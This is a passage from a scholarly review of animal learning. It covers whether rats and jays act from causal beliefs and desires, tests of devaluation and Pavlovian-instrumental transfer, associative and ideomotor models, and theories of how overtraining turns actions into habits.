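On the first trial, the jays in both groups mostly stored the food they had not just eaten. On later trials, the birds whose needs would change began to favour the food they had just eaten, which they would want at recovery. If only the food's appeal at the time of storing had influenced them, they should have kept storing mostly the other food.

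This would refute a version of the criterion in which only current needs can give an outcome value. Incentive learning already gives us a reason to reject that version, because a full rat can act on the value pellets had when it was hungry. A rat pressing for food eats it within seconds, so its needs barely change between acting and eating, but a jay's needs can change between storing food and eating it. The criterion can cover both cases if the relevant value is the one the agent assigns, when it acts, to having the outcome when it arrives. An animal could estimate this value by anticipating its future state and using what it has learned about the outcome's value in that state.

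The study therefore extends the desire criterion, but it does not show that the jays met it. The birds changed what they stored only after they had recovered food at least once. Finding a food they wanted may have strengthened their tendency to store it, as the Law of Effect would predict, without any representation of a future need. This explanation is less attractive because the reward would have had to act across a long delay and outweigh the bird's current lack of interest in the food, but the study does not rule it out. The study is also weak evidence of a causal belief, because jays store food without training and, as in Clayton and Dickinson's study, the researchers did not vary what storing achieved.

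A stronger test would use a signal the birds had learned about separately to change what they could expect to need at recovery. It would then measure what they stored before they had recovered anything under the new arrangement.

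## How the causal representation and the value combine

A rat that represents pressing as the cause of pellets, and wants pellets, still needs some process that turns this knowledge and desire into a press. In 2007 Balleine and Sean Ostlund pointed out that knowing which outcome a response leads to does not settle what to do, because an animal could use the same knowledge to avoid the response. Theorists have mainly explained how the animal gets from knowledge and desire to action in three ways. On one account, the animal infers what to do from propositions. According to ideomotor theory, thinking of an outcome triggers the movement that has produced it before. In Dickinson and Balleine's associative-cybernetic model, the animal starts to consider a movement, this reminds it of the outcome, and the outcome's value then promotes or suppresses the movement.

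### Inference from propositions

A proposition can be true or false, and it specifies how the things it is about are related. On the inferential account, the rat literally carries out a practical inference:

- Pressing the lever causes access to pellets.
- Access to pellets is worth having now.
- So press the lever.

This account easily explains the devaluation results. A rat that learns that sugar is disgusting loses the second premise and can no longer draw the conclusion, even if it has not touched the lever since. The account also supports the claim that Heyes and Dickinson's argument depends on, that the rat presses because of what its belief and desire are about.

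But this account describes what a mechanism would have to achieve more than how it would work. It doesn't explain why the rat draws this inference and not one of the many others its beliefs would allow, or how the conclusion produces movement. It also doesn't explain why rats often press less after devaluation instead of stopping. The other two accounts start from movement and use only associations, which are links through which one representation activates another.

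### Ideomotor theory

William James made ideomotor theory well known in 1890. According to the theory, when an infant waves an arm and a rattle sounds, a link forms between the movement and the sound. Later, thinking of the sound activates the movement, and the arm waves unless another thought prevents it. The infant learns the link from movement to effect but uses it in reverse. This is close to the principle that Thorndike thought psychology did not need.

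Experiments show that the effect of a movement can prompt that movement. Meck (1985) let rats press two levers, each followed by a signal of a different duration, and then used the signals to indicate which lever would produce food. Rats learned faster when the correct lever was the one that had previously produced the signal than when it was the other lever.

Elsner and Hommel (2001) found something similar in people. Their volunteers pressed a left or right key as they liked, and one key always produced a low tone and the other a high tone. The tones did not matter at this stage. When the tones later served as signals to respond, volunteers were quicker if they had to answer each tone with the key that had produced it. When they were free to press either key, they tended to choose that one.

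These results support the link, but they don't address the role of value. Nobody in the second experiment wanted a high tone. An ideomotor link would explain goal-directed action only if wanting an outcome made the animal act and no longer wanting it made the animal stop.

### Signals that boost an action

Food signals provide a way to test this. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a signal for a food makes an animal work harder at an action that has earned the same food, even though the animal has never performed the action while the signal was on. A rat might learn that a tone predicts sugar and, in separate sessions, that a lever earns sugar and a chain earns pellets. When the tone sounds, the rat presses the lever more but does not pull the chain more. Researchers call this "specific" transfer, to distinguish it from "general" transfer, in which a food signal can increase any food-seeking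 action.

Ideomotor theory explains specific transfer well. The tone activates the idea of sugar, which activates the press. An experiment Rescorla published in 1992 suggests that rats use what they learned about the response's effect. He rewarded a response with one food while the surroundings led the rats to expect another. Later, the rats responded more when given a signal for the food the response had produced, but not when given a signal for the food they had expected.

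Devaluation poses a problem for ideomotor theory. Rescorla (1994), in *Transfer of instrumental control mediated by a devalued outcome*, taught rats to poke their noses into a hole for pellets during one signal and for sugar solution during another, using a light and a noise as the signals. The rats then learned to press a lever for one of these foods and pull a chain for the other. The light and noise were not purely Pavlovian signals, because they indicated what a nose poke would earn, but the logic of the test is the same.

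In one experiment, Rescorla paired both foods with illness until the rats rejected them. Each signal still increased the response that had earned the same food. In another experiment, he made only one of the foods repellent. He had also let both responses earn a third food, a starch-based sugar called polycose, so that the rats would keep making the response that had earned the repellent food. This kept the two response rates close enough for a fair comparison, and the signal for the repellent food increased responding about as much as the signal for the good one.

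A third experiment used four foods, two of which became repellent. Every signal and every response had been paired with one good and one repellent food, so no signal or response was more attractive overall. A signal raised responding by about the same amount whether the food it shared with the response was good or repellent. However, this design could not show that the shared food caused the increase.

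Rescorla acknowledged that the foods may have kept some value even though the rats did not eat them. But Holland found in 2004 that transfer from ordinary Pavlovian signals also persists after the food has become repellent, so the result does not depend on Rescorla's use of nose pokes.

If thinking of sugar is enough to make a rat press, as ideomotor theory holds, the rat should press whether or not it wants sugar. That seems to happen when a signal for sugar is present, but without the signal, devaluing the sugar makes rats press less. Ideomotor theory can therefore explain why the signal increases pressing, but it needs a further process to explain why rats usually work for what they want. The signal's effect after devaluation is also a problem for an inferential account of transfer, because a rat that took the signal to mean that pressing would now produce sugar should have ignored the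 signal once sugar disgusted it.

### Satiety and human studies

Not every study finds that transfer survives devaluation. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, rats that had drunk their fill of one solution no longer pressed a lever more in response to a signal for that solution than to other signals. Signals for the other solution still produced specific transfer. The study attributes this to habituation. After an hour of drinking a solution, a rat may be temporarily less able to bring its flavour to mind, and the signal can't produce specific transfer without evoking that flavour.

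This explanation is reasonable because ordinary feeding, which makes all food less valuable, leaves specific transfer intact. However, the experimenters did not measure habituation separately, and two other studies from 2022 found no such loss after satiety. Those studies gave the rats both levers at once, so pressing one lever could have affected pressing the other.

Results in people are also mixed. *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (2016) lists human studies in which a signal for a food or drug kept boosting a response after the outcome had lost value, but reports that the effect disappeared when the outcomes became aversive. Weak devaluation could explain some of the earlier findings, because a person who is full may still not mind a piece of chocolate, while hardly anyone wants a drink that tastes foul. Seabrooke, Hogarth and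 colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, examined the resulting dispute over whether these effects in people are automatic. Weak devaluation is a less likely explanation for the rat experiments that used illness, because the rats refused the food.

### Could value act on the thought of the outcome?

A defender of ideomotor theory could say that value determines which outcomes come to mind, and that the thought of an outcome then triggers the action. A hungry person thinks about lunch without seeing any, and a person who has just eaten does not. A signal can make an animal think of an outcome that would not otherwise have come to mind, which would explain why ordinary pressing depends on the outcome's current value but transfer does not.

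In a model that Mannella and colleagues proposed in 2013, an outcome's value helps the brain select it as a goal, and the selected goal activates the actions that have led to it. They argue that researchers have paid too much attention to links from actions to outcomes and too little to links from outcomes to actions.

Brain damage shows that the two influences are at least partly separate. The nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, has an inner part called the core and an outer part called the shell. Damage to them has opposite effects:

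| Damage | Does devaluation still reduce the action? | Does a signal still boost the action that earned the same food? |
|---|---|---|
| Accumbens core | No | Yes |
| Accumbens shell | Yes | No |

Corbit, Muir and Balleine reported this pattern in 2001. If one process produced both effects, damage that abolished one should have weakened the other. But the pattern does not refute the revised ideomotor theory, because value could reach the idea of the outcome through the core and signals could reach it through the shell. The idea could then activate the response through the same link in either case.

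A more serious problem for the revised theory is that animals also avoid producing some outcomes. Polack, McConnell and Miller (2012) let rats produce a harmless sound, then paired the sound with an unpleasant event. Afterwards, the rats avoided doing what might produce the sound, but not if the event was no longer unpleasant or if they had heard the sound many times without it. If the thought of the sound were enough to make the rats act, being reminded of the sound should have made them produce it. To hold back, a rat has to connect the act to its effect before acting, so it needs a link that runs from the act to the effect.

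### The associative-cybernetic model

Dickinson and Balleine developed the associative-cybernetic model in the early 1990s. It uses the forward link, from action to outcome. Its four parts are a habit memory, an associative memory, an incentive system and a motor system. The model is called "cybernetic" because the incentive system gives feedback to the motor system.

Suppose that someone who has often bought ice cream from a van sees one parked across the street.

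1. In the habit memory, the sight of the van has a link with walking up to it, because ice cream has followed this response in the past. The link activates the response a little, but too weakly to produce it.
2. The same activation reaches the associative memory, where a representation of walking up to the van activates a representation of ice cream.
3. The representation of ice cream activates the incentive system to an extent that depends on the value the person has learned to assign to ice cream in their present state, through incentive learning.
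4. The incentive system excites the motor system. Walking to the van is already partly active there, so this extra excitation is enough to start the person walking.

The excitation in the last step would strengthen any active response. It strengthens the right one only because the person was already about to walk to the van when they thought of ice cream. If ice cream had made the person ill, and they had since tasted it again with disgust, the incentive system would inhibit the motor system and they would stay where they were.

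We can put rough numbers on this, though they are only an illustration. Suppose the person walks if total activation in the motor system exceeds 1, and that

activation = habit strength + (strength of the link from action to outcome × value of the outcome)

If habit strength is 0.5, the link is 0.8 and the value is 1, activation is 0.5 + (0.8 × 1) = 1.3, and the person goes to the van. After two large ice creams, the value might fall to 0.2. Activation is then 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.66, which is too low for the person to go.

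The causal belief and the value of the outcome multiply because neither is a reason to act without the other. If they added instead, a starving rat would have a reason to press a lever that had never produced food. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) likewise describes the value of an action as the product of its contingency with an outcome and the desirability of that outcome.

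The model explains choice by assuming that the habit memory suggests actions one at a time. A rat facing a lever and a chain is briefly inclined to press, and thinks of sugar, then briefly inclined to pull, and thinks of pellets. If sugar now disgusts it, only the inclination to pull is strengthened. Recordings from rats in mazes provide some indirect support. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) reports that cells that normally fire when a rat is in a certain place also fire before it chooses a route, in an order that follows first one option and then the other. These cells concern places, not lever presses, but their firing suggests that rats consider where an action would take them.

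Specific transfer is one of two findings that are hard to explain with the model. In the model, a signal for sugar would activate the incentive system through the representation of sugar, and the resulting excitation would strengthen any active response and disappear once sugar lost its value. In specific transfer, however, the signal strengthens only the response that earns sugar, and it continues to do so after sugar loses its value. Balleine and Ostlund therefore combined the model with ideomotor theory. On their account, links from outcomes to responses help to select a response, while links from responses to outcomes, together with the outcome's value, determine whether the animal performs it.

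This combination could also explain Rescorla's results. On this account, the signal made the rats think of a repellent food and then of pressing, and they pressed because pressing had also earned polycose, which they still liked. Rescorla considered such an explanation himself. But in a 1990 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla, the responses earned no third food, and transfer still occurred. Either the devalued food was still worth something to those rats, or a signal can sometimes produce an action without any check on its value.

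The other difficulty is that if habit memory supplies the candidate for every goal-directed action, an animal without habits should not be able to act at all. Yet Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found in 2004 that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region that supports habits, still press levers and still adjust when the outcome loses value. Some other part of the brain may supply candidate actions in these rats. But the result does not fit well with the simple version of the model, in which one habit memory both supplies them and produces habits.

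### Damage that separates contingency from value

On all three accounts, an animal needs both a representation linking the action to the outcome and a way to factor in the outcome's value. Brain damage should sometimes affect one without the other.

Griffiths and colleagues report that rats need parts of the prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum to learn how an action and its outcome are related. Damage to these regions also makes rats insensitive to devaluation, as expected, because the devaluation test depends on the same knowledge.

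Mannella and colleagues note that damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, prevents the devaluation effect only if it occurs before training. Rats therefore need the region to learn what an action leads to, but not to use what they have learned. Damage to the back of the dorsomedial striatum also prevents the effect, whether the damage occurs before or after training.

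Other regions deal mainly with value, and here too researchers have separated learning from use. If experimenters switch off a rat's basolateral amygdala while it eats its fill of a food, the rat does not work less for that food afterwards. If they switch the region off after the meal, the rat works less, as normal. Rats with damage to the gustatory part of the insular cortex, which processes taste, fail to adjust in extinction, when pressing delivers no food, but they do adjust if pressing delivers the food. They seem able to register that a food in their mouth has lost its value but unable to recall this when the food is absent. These results fit the theory of incentive learning.

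Damage to the accumbens core again gives the clearest separation between contingency and value. Rats with this damage do not selectively reduce an action whose outcome has lost value, but they do reduce an action when free food makes it unnecessary. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the core allows changes in value to affect performance and does not store the relation between action and outcome. The damage also makes rats respond less vigorously, which could hide a devaluation effect, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the same rats responded enough to show an effect of contingency.

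The opposite separation also occurs. Corbit and Balleine found in 2000 that rats with damage to the dorsal hippocampus adjusted to devaluation but not to a loss of contingency. With Ostlund, they traced this failure in 2002 to the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that communicates with the hippocampus. The main results are as follows:

| Damage | Adjusts to a change in value | Adjusts to a change in contingency |
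|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex, before training | No | No |
| Posterior dorsomedial striatum | No | No |
| Accumbens core | No | Yes |
| Dorsal hippocampus and its entorhinal connections | Yes | No |

A rat can therefore show one kind of sensitivity without the other, but the two kinds do not correspond exactly to the two criteria. A rat in the bottom row still works less for sugar when sugar disgusts it, so it must connect sugar with something about the action or the lever. But it apparently can't take account of how often sugar arrives without a press. It may have learned that sugar follows pressing, but not whether pressing makes sugar more likely.

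Rats with damage to the core are also hard to classify. They may have a causal belief but lack an effective desire. Alternatively, they may have lost goal-directed control altogether and still pass the contingency test, since a rat can adjust to contingency without representing anything as a cause.

### Whether an association can be a belief about a cause

In the associative-cybernetic model, the rat's knowledge of what pressing does is a link through which the idea of pressing activates the idea of pellets. But the belief criterion requires the rat to represent that pressing causes pellets, and it isn't obvious how a link could represent that rather than just that the two go together.

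Suppose a man opens his window every evening just before the church bells ring. Opening the window comes to remind him of the bells, which he enjoys. In the model, this link and the value of the bells would combine as they do for ice cream, so when he wanted to hear the bells, he would open the window to make them ring. A real person would not do this, because he would believe that opening the window coincides with the bells but does not cause them to ring.

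Dickinson had two main reasons for preferring a propositional belief. First, as he argued in his work with Heyes, only something with the right content can justify an action. A link that makes the rat think of pellets gives it no reason to press, even if the thought leads to a press. Second, as he argued in his 1980 textbook *Contemporary Animal Learning Theory*, a proposition can describe a relation between events without specifying what the animal should do. The same belief can therefore combine with different desires and other beliefs, including ones the animal acquired later and elsewhere.

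Associationists have a good reply to the second reason, which is that links can also combine. The rats in the experiment by Polack and colleagues learned the two relations at different times, but one link from the act to the sound and another from the sound to the unpleasant event would be enough to make them hold back. The incentive system in Dickinson and Balleine's model provides the flexibility, because the same link can promote or suppress an action depending on the outcome's value.

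They can also partly answer the problem of the window. If the man sometimes leaves the window shut and the bells ring anyway, many associative theories predict that the time of day will become linked with the bells and that the window's link with them will weaken. Such links track contingency, which is a fair guide to what causes what. But if he has never left the window shut, only his knowledge of how bells work tells him that the window is irrelevant. A rat that had always pressed a lever just before food arrived would have no such knowledge, and it would be unreasonable to deny it a causal belief merely because it made a mistake that a person would avoid.

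Dickinson took up the first reason in *Associative learning and animal cognition* (2012), where he defended a more favourable view of associations. A link alone does not produce rational behaviour, but when it operates inside the associative-cybernetic model, the animal performs actions whose outcomes it values and refrains from the rest, much as if it had reasoned from a causal belief. On this view, rationality depends on how the whole system uses the link, which fits the functional definition of belief generally used in this literature.

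The two sides may also be less opposed than they look. *Associative learning as higher-order cognition* (2018) describes how almost every new piece of evidence for reasoning in animals has prompted an explanation in terms of associative learning, and argues that the two can be compatible. If "associative learning" just means that behaviour changes because events have occurred together, then forming a proposition about those events could produce that change. The disagreement remains if the term refers to the formation of links.

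In 2006, Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats distinguish producing an event from observing it. The rats learned that a light came before a tone and also before food. Rats that then heard the tone looked for food, as if they had inferred that the light had occurred. Rats that produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever looked for food less often. This would be expected if they understood that their press, not the light, had caused the tone. If they had only linked the tone with food, they should have looked for food equally often in both cases.

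Dwyer, Starns and Honey disputed this interpretation in 2009, arguing that pressing the lever simply interfered with checking for food. The objection is serious because a rat cannot be at the lever and the food cup at the same time. So the experiment does not establish that rats distinguish causing an outcome from merely accompanying it, though it does show how one might test whether they do.

### Beliefs without concepts

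There may be a third option besides a bare link and a sentence-like proposition. Shea, a philosopher, and the neuroscientists Krug and Tobler argue that a representation can be true or false as a whole without having meaningful parts. Their example is a restaurant where customers order by number. On the waiter's slip, "142" means Sichuan beef with rice, and "147" means beef in oyster sauce with noodles. Each number is a complete instruction to the chef, but no part of it stands for beef. The chef can't read off the numbers how much beef to fetch, but he could if the waiter had written out the dishes in English.

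Shea and colleagues call a representation "conceptual" if it is built from parts that the thinker can reuse in other thoughts, as a written order is. The numbers are not built this way, so they are nonconceptual. A rat might likewise have a single state that means that pressing brings pellets, with no separate part that means "causes", and that state could still be a causal belief.

The proposal leaves open what would make the state mean "pressing brings pellets" rather than "pellets go with pressing". Shea and colleagues accept that what makes something a genuine representation is controversial, but suggest that it depends partly on how the users of the representation respond. If so, the rat's state most plausibly represents a cause when it leads the rat to press for pellets it wants, and stops doing so once pressing no longer affects whether pellets come. An intact rat meets this standard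 better than a rat with hippocampal damage, whose pressing depends on the food's value but not on whether the food would come anyway.

Shea and colleagues also suspect that rats' goal-directed actions use only nonconceptual representations, because rats generalise so little. They cite the rats that favoured sugar solution when thirsty only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. A person could think of the solution as a liquid, remember that liquids quench thirst, and work for it at once. Shipley and Colwill reported in 1996 that their rats did not need to have drunk the solution while thirsty. But their solution contained 8% sugar, compared with 20% in Dickinson and Balleine's work, so it may have seemed more like water.

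A macaque that has learned to move its eyes right when white dots drift right may likewise have to learn again when the dots are black. Shea and colleagues do not treat narrow generalisation as proof that an animal lacks concepts, because an animal with concepts might fail to use them when choosing an action. An animal with enough nonconceptual representations could also generalise widely.

Their main example from rats also has another explanation. The thirsty rat may represent the solution well enough and still need to taste it, because tasting is how an outcome gets its value. Dickinson had the concepts of watermelon and sickness, yet he still went looking for watermelon after his illness. If someone with those concepts can make this mistake, a rat's similar mistake is weak evidence about the form in which it represents the effects of its actions.

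## How training turns goal-directed actions into habits

After enough practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it now finds disgusting, although it would have pressed less if the food had become disgusting earlier in training. Most researchers think a habit controls the pressing by then, but they disagree about which feature of the training produces the habit and whether the habit replaces goal-directed control or works alongside it.

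### Ratio and interval schedules

Holman in 1975 and Adams in 1980 were the first to devalue a rat's reward after training, and they found no effect. Rats that had learned to reject the reward pressed as much in extinction as rats that still liked it. Both experimenters used an interval schedule, in which only the first press after a certain time delivers the reward. Adams and Dickinson found an effect of devaluation in 1981 using a ratio schedule, in which a certain number of presses produces the reward. In both kinds of schedule, the required time or number usually varies unpredictably around an average.

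A rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much on a ratio schedule but hardly any more on an interval schedule. Suppose one lever delivers a pellet for every 10 presses on average, and another makes a pellet available an average of 60 seconds after the last one. A rat that presses the interval lever 10 times a minute waits about 60 seconds for a pellet to become available and another 6 seconds until its next press, so it earns 60/66 = 0.91 pellets a minute.

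| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio lever | Pellets per minute, interval lever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.98 |

In a 1983 study by Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams, devaluation affected rats trained on a ratio schedule but not rats trained on an interval schedule, even though both groups were fed at the same rate. The same difference appeared when each press had the same chance of producing food in both groups. Rats press faster on ratio schedules and so may earn more food, but neither the amount of food nor the chance of reward could explain these results.

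### Longer training and a second lever

In 1982 Adams found that rats stopped adjusting to devaluation if he trained them for long enough. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, say that rats typically still adjust after around 250 rewarded presses but no longer do after around 500.

Rats that train for longer also eat more of the food while hungry, which may explain some of the effect. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, eating the pellets while full no longer reduced later pressing if the rats had been overtrained. A second study traced this resistance to the overtrained rats' greater experience of eating the pellets while hungry, not to their extra pressing. Perhaps a rat that has eaten hundreds of pellets while hungry needs more than one meal while full to lower the value it places on them. If so, it still presses because it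 wants pellets, but it is relying on an outdated value. This explanation doesn't work as well for Adams's rats, because illness had turned them against the food.

Overtraining is less likely to turn an action into a habit when rats can choose between two actions. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave one group two levers at once, each earning a different food on an interval schedule. Another group had one lever that earned one of the foods, and received the other food without having to press for it. After extensive training, devaluing a food reduced pressing on the lever that earned it in the rats with two levers but not in the rats with one. Both groups had eaten both foods, so variety of food alone does not keep an action goal-directed.

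### Tracking how two rates vary together

Perez and Dickinson try to explain all of these results in *A theory of actions and habits* (2020). They propose that the strength of a rat's causal belief about pressing depends on the correlation between its rate of pressing and the rate of outcomes. In their theory, the rat's short-term memory divides a recent stretch of time into samples and records the number of presses and outcomes in each. The correlation is 1 if the two numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

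Suppose that a rat's memory holds four samples, in which it pressed 5, 10, 15 and 20 times. The correlation depends on the outcomes in the same samples:

| Outcomes in the four samples | Correlation with 5, 10, 15 and 20 presses |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | about 0.45 |

To calculate these correlations, we first subtract the average from each number. The presses average 12.5, so their differences from the average are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the squares of these differences add up to 125. The outcomes in the lower row average 1.5, so their differences are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the squares add up to 1. We then multiply each press difference by the matching outcome difference and add the results, which gives 3.75 − 1.25 − 1.25 + 3.75 = 5. The correlation is this sum divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, or 5/√(125 × 1) ≈ 0.45. For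 the upper row, the same steps give 25/√(125 × 5) = 1.

Four samples are a small basis for a belief, so the rat also keeps a longer-term estimate, which it revises each time it calculates a new correlation:

new estimate = old estimate + *θ* × (latest correlation − old estimate)

Here *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the rat learns. If the old estimate is 1, the latest correlation is 0.45 and *θ* is 0.1, the new estimate is 1 + 0.1 × (0.45 − 1) = 0.945. An extinction test delivers no outcomes to correlate with pressing, so the rat has to rely on the estimate it formed in training.

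The correlation between a rat's rate of pressing and the food it gets is high on a ratio schedule because more presses earn more food. It can also be positive early in training on an interval schedule, because a new rat presses in bursts and gets no pellets while it is away from the lever. With practice, the rat presses more steadily. If it presses 15, 16, 15 and 16 times in successive samples and gets 1, 0, 1 and 2 pellets, the correlation is 0. Pressing still earns every pellet, but the rat no longer stops long enough to experience what happens when it doesn't press.

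With two levers, a rat must leave one to press the other. Suppose that over four samples a rat presses the left lever 15, 16, 0 and 0 times and earns 1, 2, 0 and 0 pellets from it, because it spends the last two samples at the right lever. The correlation between left presses and their pellets is then about 0.92. According to the theory, a high correlation like this kept Kosaki and Dickinson's rats sensitive to devaluation.

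People respond more on ratio schedules than on matched interval schedules, which gives the theory some support. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* also reports that they responded equally on two kinds of interval schedule that had the same correlational properties but different chances of reward. This fits the theory, but response rate does not show whether people are responding for the sake of the outcome.

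A correlation is an odd measure of how strongly to believe that an action works, because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If the four samples had contained 10, 20, 30 and 40 outcomes instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would still have been 1, although each press would have produced ten times as many outcomes.

### Why some pressing survives devaluation

In Perez and Dickinson's theory, a separate habit system strengthens pressing when food closely follows a press. The change depends on prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted, so surprising food strengthens the habit more than expected food. Devaluing the food does not weaken the habit until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

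The two systems both contribute to pressing, and the theory adds their contributions together:

strength of pressing = (estimated correlation × value of the outcome) + habit strength

This has the same form as the sum in the ice-cream example of the associative-cybernetic model. Perez and Dickinson add an account of where the strength of the link between action and outcome comes from. With some invented numbers, the equation gives:

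| Training | Estimated correlation | Habit strength | Strength if the value is 1 | Strength if the value is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, ratio schedule | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Extended, interval schedule | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the upper row, devaluation removes most of the pressing but leaves the part that comes from habit. This would explain why Adams and Dickinson's rats did not stop completely in 1981. In the lower row, devaluation reduces pressing only slightly. An experimenter with a dozen rats would probably miss the drop and conclude that the pressing was pure habit, although the rat's desire for the food was still contributing a little.

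Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, report a result that is easier to understand if the goal-directed and habitual contributions to an action add together. In one experiment, 24 rats had access to two levers, one at a time, and earned the same pellets from both. A "rich" lever delivered pellets every 15 seconds on average, and a "lean" lever every 90 seconds. The experimenters then made half of the rats averse to the pellets. Compared with the other rats, these rats reduced their pressing more on the rich lever than on the lean one, yet, relative to their usual rate, they also still pressed the rich lever more. They had stopped eating the pellets altogether, so a remaining taste for them does not explain why they kept pressing.

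The rich schedule may have strengthened both goal-directed control and habit. If habits grew only at the expense of goal-directed control, the lever with the larger drop should have had less pressing left over. But if belief and value contributed, say, 0.6 and habit 0.3 on the rich lever, against 0.3 and 0.1 on the lean lever, we would expect the rich lever to show both a larger drop and more leftover pressing. Hu and colleagues regard this explanation as speculative. They also point out that frequently rewarded behaviour generally resists disruption better, and even the rats that still liked the pellets kept up their pressing better on the rich lever.

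If the contributions add together, one press can have both kinds of cause, which is a problem for the criterion. Suppose a rat presses whenever the total exceeds 0.5, and belief and value together contribute 0.3 and habit another 0.3. The rat would not have pressed without its belief and desire, but it would not have pressed without the habit either. It seems wrong to call this press simply goal-directed or simply habitual. It makes more sense to ask how much the pressing depends on what the rat believes and wants.

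A devaluation test can roughly show how goal-directed a rat's lever pressing is overall, but not what caused any particular press. If a rat presses half as much after devaluation, each earlier press may have been partly goal-directed and partly habitual, or half the presses may have been goal-directed and the rest habitual. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because both would produce the same average.

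### Habits as parts of plans

Balleine and Dezfouli favour a hierarchical account in which goal-directed control selects habits. In their account, movements that an animal regularly makes in the same order become joined into a single unit, or chunk, which the animal chooses to achieve some goal. Once the chunk is under way, each movement leads to the next without any check on what the last one achieved. This saves the animal from evaluating every step, but it also causes mistakes. Dezfouli and colleagues give the example of someone who means to take off only their shoes and takes off their socks as well. They also mention a monkey that had learned to press a sequence of buttons for a reward and would finish the sequence even if the reward came partway through.

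A rat in a chamber presses the lever, goes to the food cup, eats, and presses again. With enough repetition, going to the cup and pressing the lever could become a chunk, a sequence performed as a single action, with the pellet arriving in the middle. When the rat decides whether to start the chunk, it considers the value of the whole chunk and not of anything inside it, so it keeps pressing after the pellet has become disgusting.

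But the rat must have some reason to start the chunk. If it starts the chunk to get food, making the food disgusting should stop it, and Balleine and Dezfouli accept that devaluing a chunk's own outcome can make the rat perform the chunk less. If the chunk instead keeps a value from past rewards, regardless of what those rewards are worth now, then choosing it fails the desire criterion. The account would then describe how the rat organises its habits, but the claim that a goal-directed system selects them would be harder to justify.

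An experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, described by Balleine and Dezfouli, provides direct evidence of chunking in rats. The researchers recorded whether the rats followed each press with a trip to the food cup. Devaluing the food reduced presses followed by a trip less than it reduced presses without one. The rats also followed a larger proportion of their presses with a trip when pressing for the devalued food than when pressing for the other food. They had little reason to collect food they no longer wanted, so they were probably carrying out a routine.

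Dezfouli and colleagues also predicted that an overtrained rat would return to goal-directed control during a long extinction test. They reasoned that chunks are worth their mistakes only when time is valuable, and that a rat's time becomes less valuable when food stops coming. To test this, they trained 20 rats on interval schedules until each had earned about 450 servings of sugar solution, then made half of them averse to it. The two groups pressed about equally in the first five minutes of the test (p = 0.91). In the last five, the averse rats pressed less than the others (p = 0.016).

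This result is striking because the effect in most devaluation tests is strongest at the beginning and then fades. It shows that the overtrained rats still remembered what the lever used to produce, but not that chunks had broken up. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of food may have made the chamber seem like a different or less predictable place. Alternatively, according to the additive theory, the habit may at first have been strong enough to keep both groups pressing near their maximum, and the difference in what they wanted may have shown only after unrewarded presses had weakened the habit.

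The two theories make the same prediction about rats with two levers, but for different reasons. According to the hierarchical account, these rats sometimes press the left lever after eating and sometimes press the right, so no fixed sequence forms. The difference between ratio and interval schedules is harder to explain with this account, because rats alternate between the lever and the cup on both schedules.

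If the hierarchical account is right, whether behaviour is goal-directed may depend on whether we assess a whole chunk of actions or a single action within it. A rat could start a chunk because it wants what the chunk leads to, but press the lever partway through only because pressing comes next. In that case, only the chunk would meet the criterion.

### Later tests in rats and mice

Some recent experiments support the theory's prediction that ratio training keeps an action goal-directed. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, ten rats earned sugar solution with every fifth press and still adjusted to devaluation after 43 sessions. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule adjusted after 50 sessions and again after at least 100, although some individuals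 became less sensitive over time. Adams's overtrained rats are an exception, because they also had ratio training but did not adjust. If a schedule rewards every press, the correlation between the rates of pressing and reward is 1 as long as the rat's rate of pressing varies, so it is hard to see how practice could reduce it.

Signals create a similar problem for the rate correlation, which does not take them into account. Rats in the lever-insertion study quickly became insensitive to devaluation if the lever entered the chamber at the start of each trial instead of staying there throughout. These rats could not press or earn anything between trials, so the correlation should have been high. A distinctive signal can also undo the benefit of having two actions. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with two levers formed habits when a different stimulus indicated each response. A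 sudden and reliable signal may be a better trigger for a habit than a lever that is always in view.

In their other two experiments, Hu and colleagues presented two levers alternately, with a different food for each. The rats' schedule and the total number of rewards they earned varied between groups:

| Average time until the next reward | Rewards earned | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|
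| 15 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 15 seconds | 1,400 | No |
| 90 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 90 seconds | 1,400 | Yes |

Only the group given many rewards at a high rate appeared to form a habit. The evidence for that habit is rather weak, because the devaluation effect in this group was not reliably different from the effect in the group tested alongside it (p = 0.09).

The rats in the bottom row are a problem for both theories. They had one lever for about 24 minutes before the other replaced it. A rat's short-term memory would have to cover both periods for the correlation to stay high, as it does when rats switch freely, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the correlation theory needs a larger memory than it assumes. The rats also returned to the same lever after each reward during those 24 minutes, so chunks should have had plenty of opportunity to form.

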